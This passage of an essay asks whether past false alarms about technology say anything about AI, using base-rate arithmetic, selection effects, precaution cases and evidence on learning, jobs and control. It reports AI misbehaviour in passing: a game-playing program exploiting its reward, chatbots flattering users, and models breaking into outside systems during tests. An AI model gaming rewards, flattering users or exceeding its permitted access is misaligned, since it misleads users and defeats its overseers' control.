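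The general gains Follett has in mind arrived slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages grew much faster after that, but a cropper who lost his trade in 1817 might not have lived to benefit.

A warning can be right even if self-interest motivates it. People who stand to lose may exaggerate, but they also know their trade and often see the loss coming before anyone else does. Follett's own account implies this, because incumbents would have no reason to fight a technology that did them no harm. They are less reliable when they predict losses for everyone else. The croppers' ruin did not make cheap cloth bad for the country, and the loss of driving jobs would not make Waymo's cars dangerous.

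Self-interest is an even weaker explanation for some of the best-known warnings about AI, which come from people who build it. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have expressed more extreme worries about jobs than some critics on the left. Both also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though their companies profit when AI spreads. A sceptic can reply that executives use such warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, or to encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That may be true of some executives, but it is a less plausible explanation for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

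## Whether past false alarms tell us anything about AI

Follett's argument has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form goes like this:

1. People have repeatedly raised alarms over new technologies. Many were false alarms, meaning warnings of serious harm that did not come about and would not have come about even if nobody had acted.
2. Bias against change and the interests of incumbents helped to cause those alarms, and both affect how people see AI.
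3. So widespread alarm is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, and people should ask for better evidence before they obstruct it.

The strong form of the argument starts from the same history, adds that fear of AI is the same kind of fear, and concludes that this fear is unfounded. That follows only if nearly all the old alarms were false and AI shares whatever made the old technologies safe. Showing that the fears have the same causes isn't enough, because the Yorkshire croppers warned about shearing machines out of self-interest and were still largely right.

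Follett's words support the weak form of the argument. She said where resistance to AI comes from, but she did not say that every fear of AI is false. She told Jim O'Shaughnessy that climate change was "a practical problem" and not the end of the world, and that science requires people to update their beliefs when there is new evidence. If she sees AI the same way, she expects real problems that people can solve, though she did not say so.

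Marc Andreessen went further in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He used the Pessimists Archive's history to call the alarm over AI a moral panic, but conceded that a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". He considered five risks and called four of them "not actually real": that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, cause mass unemployment or produce crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and added his own fear that China will win the race to develop AI.

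Andreessen's case against extinction risk does not depend on past panics. He calls the fear a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. But a program does not have to be alive to pursue something its makers did not want. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The program learned that it could score more by driving in circles over the same targets than by finishing the race, and it kept circling even as its boat hit walls and caught fire.

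### How much seven false alarms could prove

A short calculation, which is not Follett's own, illustrates how much even a perfect record of false alarms would support the argument. Suppose that the main alarms about print, novels, trains, electricity, radio, television and video games were all false, although only two of the seven clearly were. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a short record, which assumes that every possible rate is equally likely at the outset. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no well-founded alarms in seven cases, the chance that the next one is well-founded is 1/9, or about 11 percent. It would take 98 false alarms in a row to reduce this to 1 percent.

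An 11 percent risk is high when the possible harm is a catastrophe, even though it would be low for a nuisance. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu, similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Suppose his advisers had put the chance of a pandemic at one in nine, or about 11 percent, and expected it to be as bad as the one in 1968, which killed about 33,000 Americans. The expected loss would have been about 3,700 lives, and $135 million would have been a small price for preventing most of those deaths.

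The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, count the episode as a false alarm but do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. It was reasonable to prepare for an unlikely disaster, but the preparations killed people. Follett worries that obstructing AI could likewise do harm.

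### What a collection of failed alarms leaves out

Laplace's rule also assumes that nobody chose the cases by their outcomes. If someone did, the result suffers from a selection effect, a distortion caused by how the cases were collected. For example, if people have raised 200 alarms in all, at least 100 were false whether 5 percent or 50 percent were founded. A collector who accepts only false alarms could easily find seven, or seventy, in either case, so a reader of the collection cannot tell which percentage is correct.

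Some of the alarms in the Pessimists Archive were partly right. But the archive concentrates on innovations that people now take for granted, so it leaves out many of the most harmful technologies, which people stopped using.

Asbestos is one of these. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear and credible warning about it to 1898. Britain banned the last type in 1999, and the World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

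The alarm over leaded petrol was justified. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that it would slowly poison the public, but the next year a committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good reason to ban it. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

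A well-founded alarm can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. The ozone warning is still among the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed.

They had gathered these cases from writers who complained of needless regulation. Fifteen came wholly or partly from Steven Milloy's *Junk Science Judo* (2001), which the Cato Institute published. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against reviews by scientific bodies and sorted the 88 as follows:

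| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Countermeasure with risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The four false positives were saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation and a corn disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that needless precaution is rare, but four in 88 is not the rate of false alarms, because they counted a false positive only when regulators had acted. That excludes false alarms such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The eleven unregulated cases cannot all be counted as false alarms either, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

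The count comes from an earlier paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen et al. labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a disputed statistical association as a known cause. Cox's objection applies to at least one entry, the flavouring MSG, which the review lists as a real risk although the best evidence is of brief, mild symptoms in some people after large doses.

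The Agency's first volume had the opposite selection effect from the Pessimists Archive, because it included only warnings that people had ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable.

Even if Cox is right about half of the 28 real risks, 14 of the 88 alarms that sceptics had dismissed, or 16 percent, were founded. Most of these alarms were about chemicals, drugs and pollutants, however, and it is not clear that they are a better guide to AI than alarms about novels and radio.

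### Which past cases to compare with AI

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how a new one will turn out. Quillette's 2019 essay on the Pessimists Archive, *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism*, rejects this method entirely. Its writer argues that the success of earlier inventions is irrelevant to a technology that raises new problems, such as a driverless car that collects data on its passengers. The writer also points out that forecasters missed the 2008 housing crash because their price data contained no such collapse, and suggests that somebody could fill an "Optimists' Archive" with rosy predictions that failed.

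The housing example supports using more history. American house prices had fallen nationwide in the Great Depression, so a model that went back to the 1930s would have included a crash. The writer also relies on the past, citing leaded petrol and the 95 percent of new consumer products that fail as reasons for scepticism. The product figure is weak evidence of danger, because a product that nobody buys mostly hurts its investors.

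Quillette also accuses optimists of dismissing opposition on the grounds that change will happen anyway. This is not true of Follett, who does not think progress is inevitable. But even if she is right about that, she could still be wrong about a particular danger.

"Technology" may also be too broad a reference class. It includes ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nerve gas. Almost every country has banned nerve gas, and the ban has not held back progress. Someone could just as reasonably class AI with weapons, or compare its arrival to that of a more intelligent species. The best reply is that these classes contain few cases, and that anyone who puts AI among weapons has already decided that it is dangerous. Most technologies have done more good than harm, so it is sensible to expect the same of AI until specific evidence outweighs that record. But a person can expect AI to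 turn out very well and still think a 10 percent chance of disaster is far too high.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) looks at the record of predictions about AI itself. He reports that the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, and found all but one wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears a catastrophe, correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web by themselves and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

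This record is more relevant than the history of the bicycle, but it also has a selection effect, because Bregman chose an especially inaccurate sceptic and an especially accurate pessimist. In addition, Kokotajlo's successful predictions were about AI's capabilities, and someone could predict those well and still be wrong about the harm.

### Weakened minds and companionship

Past false alarms most closely match the fear that AI will weaken the mind, since critics have said the same of writing, novels, radio and television. Aaron MacLean, a former senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, makes a careful case for this fear in *Not Letting AI Master Us* (2025). He thinks the optimists are probably right that AI will bring growth and that displaced workers will find other jobs. He also doubts that a godlike AI will destroy humanity soon, partly because progress seemed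 to him to be slowing. That reason has not held up, since in October 2026, as Bregman recounts, OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

MacLean is most worried about students. He argues that writing is a way of thinking, so a student who has a machine write an essay is like an athlete who sends a robot to lift his weights. He fears that people who never learn to think independently will not remain free. One reply is that Plato raised a similar worry about writing, and people went on thinking. MacLean's remedies, such as oral exams and writing in class, are also cheap and don't require banning AI.

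Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to MacLean's claim in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. The experiment is far better evidence than Knox had about novels or Koop had about video games, and it suggests that schools can avoid much of the harm.

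The fear of AI companions resembles the old fear of novels, which young people also read alone and out of their parents' sight. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person. The loneliness may have come before the AI use, as with depressed teenagers on Facebook.

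Unlike a novel, a chatbot responds to its user. Clark describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

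### Jobs

Andreessen's use of history is strongest on jobs. He argues that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines for hundreds of years "and yet, it never happens", because machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates jobs. This is broadly right about the last two centuries, although workers such as the Yorkshire croppers still suffered when machines replaced them.

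AI differs from earlier technologies because it may also be able to do the new jobs that replace the old ones. Transformer points out that it threatens mental work more than physical work, and that the gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones could be longer than in the Industrial Revolution, or might never close. Andreessen replies that if machines replaced all human labour, prices would fall to almost nothing and new industries would keep appearing. But new demand helps workers only if employers still need people to meet it. The economist Wassily Leontief made this point with horses, which people kept using through the age of steam but stopped needing once engines could do nearly everything horses did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

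The evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed so far. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from hires that employers never made. The report treats AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could explain some of the gap. This is not mass unemployment, but layoff counts do not include young graduates who cannot find a first job.

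### Loss of control

The old cases fit this fear poorly because a printing press or a railway can have terrible effects but does not choose means to an end. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic after working at OpenAI, compares people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He argues that engineers grow these systems more than they design them and cannot fully explain what results.

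He also worried in 2025 that AI had begun to improve parts of its successors. According to Bregman, Anthropic's AI led 1 percent of the company's AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26 percent by August.

A sceptic can reply that everyone who raised a false alarm also thought the danger was real. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe this story will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. These are good reasons to distrust an AI executive's metaphor of AI as a creature, but they do not show how AI systems behave.

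Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and it judged their behaviour misaligned. The incidents did not come close to threatening human survival, but they were a failure of control that a printing press or radio could not have produced.

Andreessen complains that the fear of extinction is unscientific because nobody can say what would disprove it. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance, but people can test smaller predictions, such as whether models break rules to finish a task and whether better training stops them. Humanity's survival of every past prediction of its end isn't reassuring either, because survivors would find only failed predictions in the record, however great the danger had been.

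Clark wants the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about misaligned systems, along with data on jobs and mental health. Follett may well dislike the compulsion, but someone who accepts the weak form of her argument should want to see those data.
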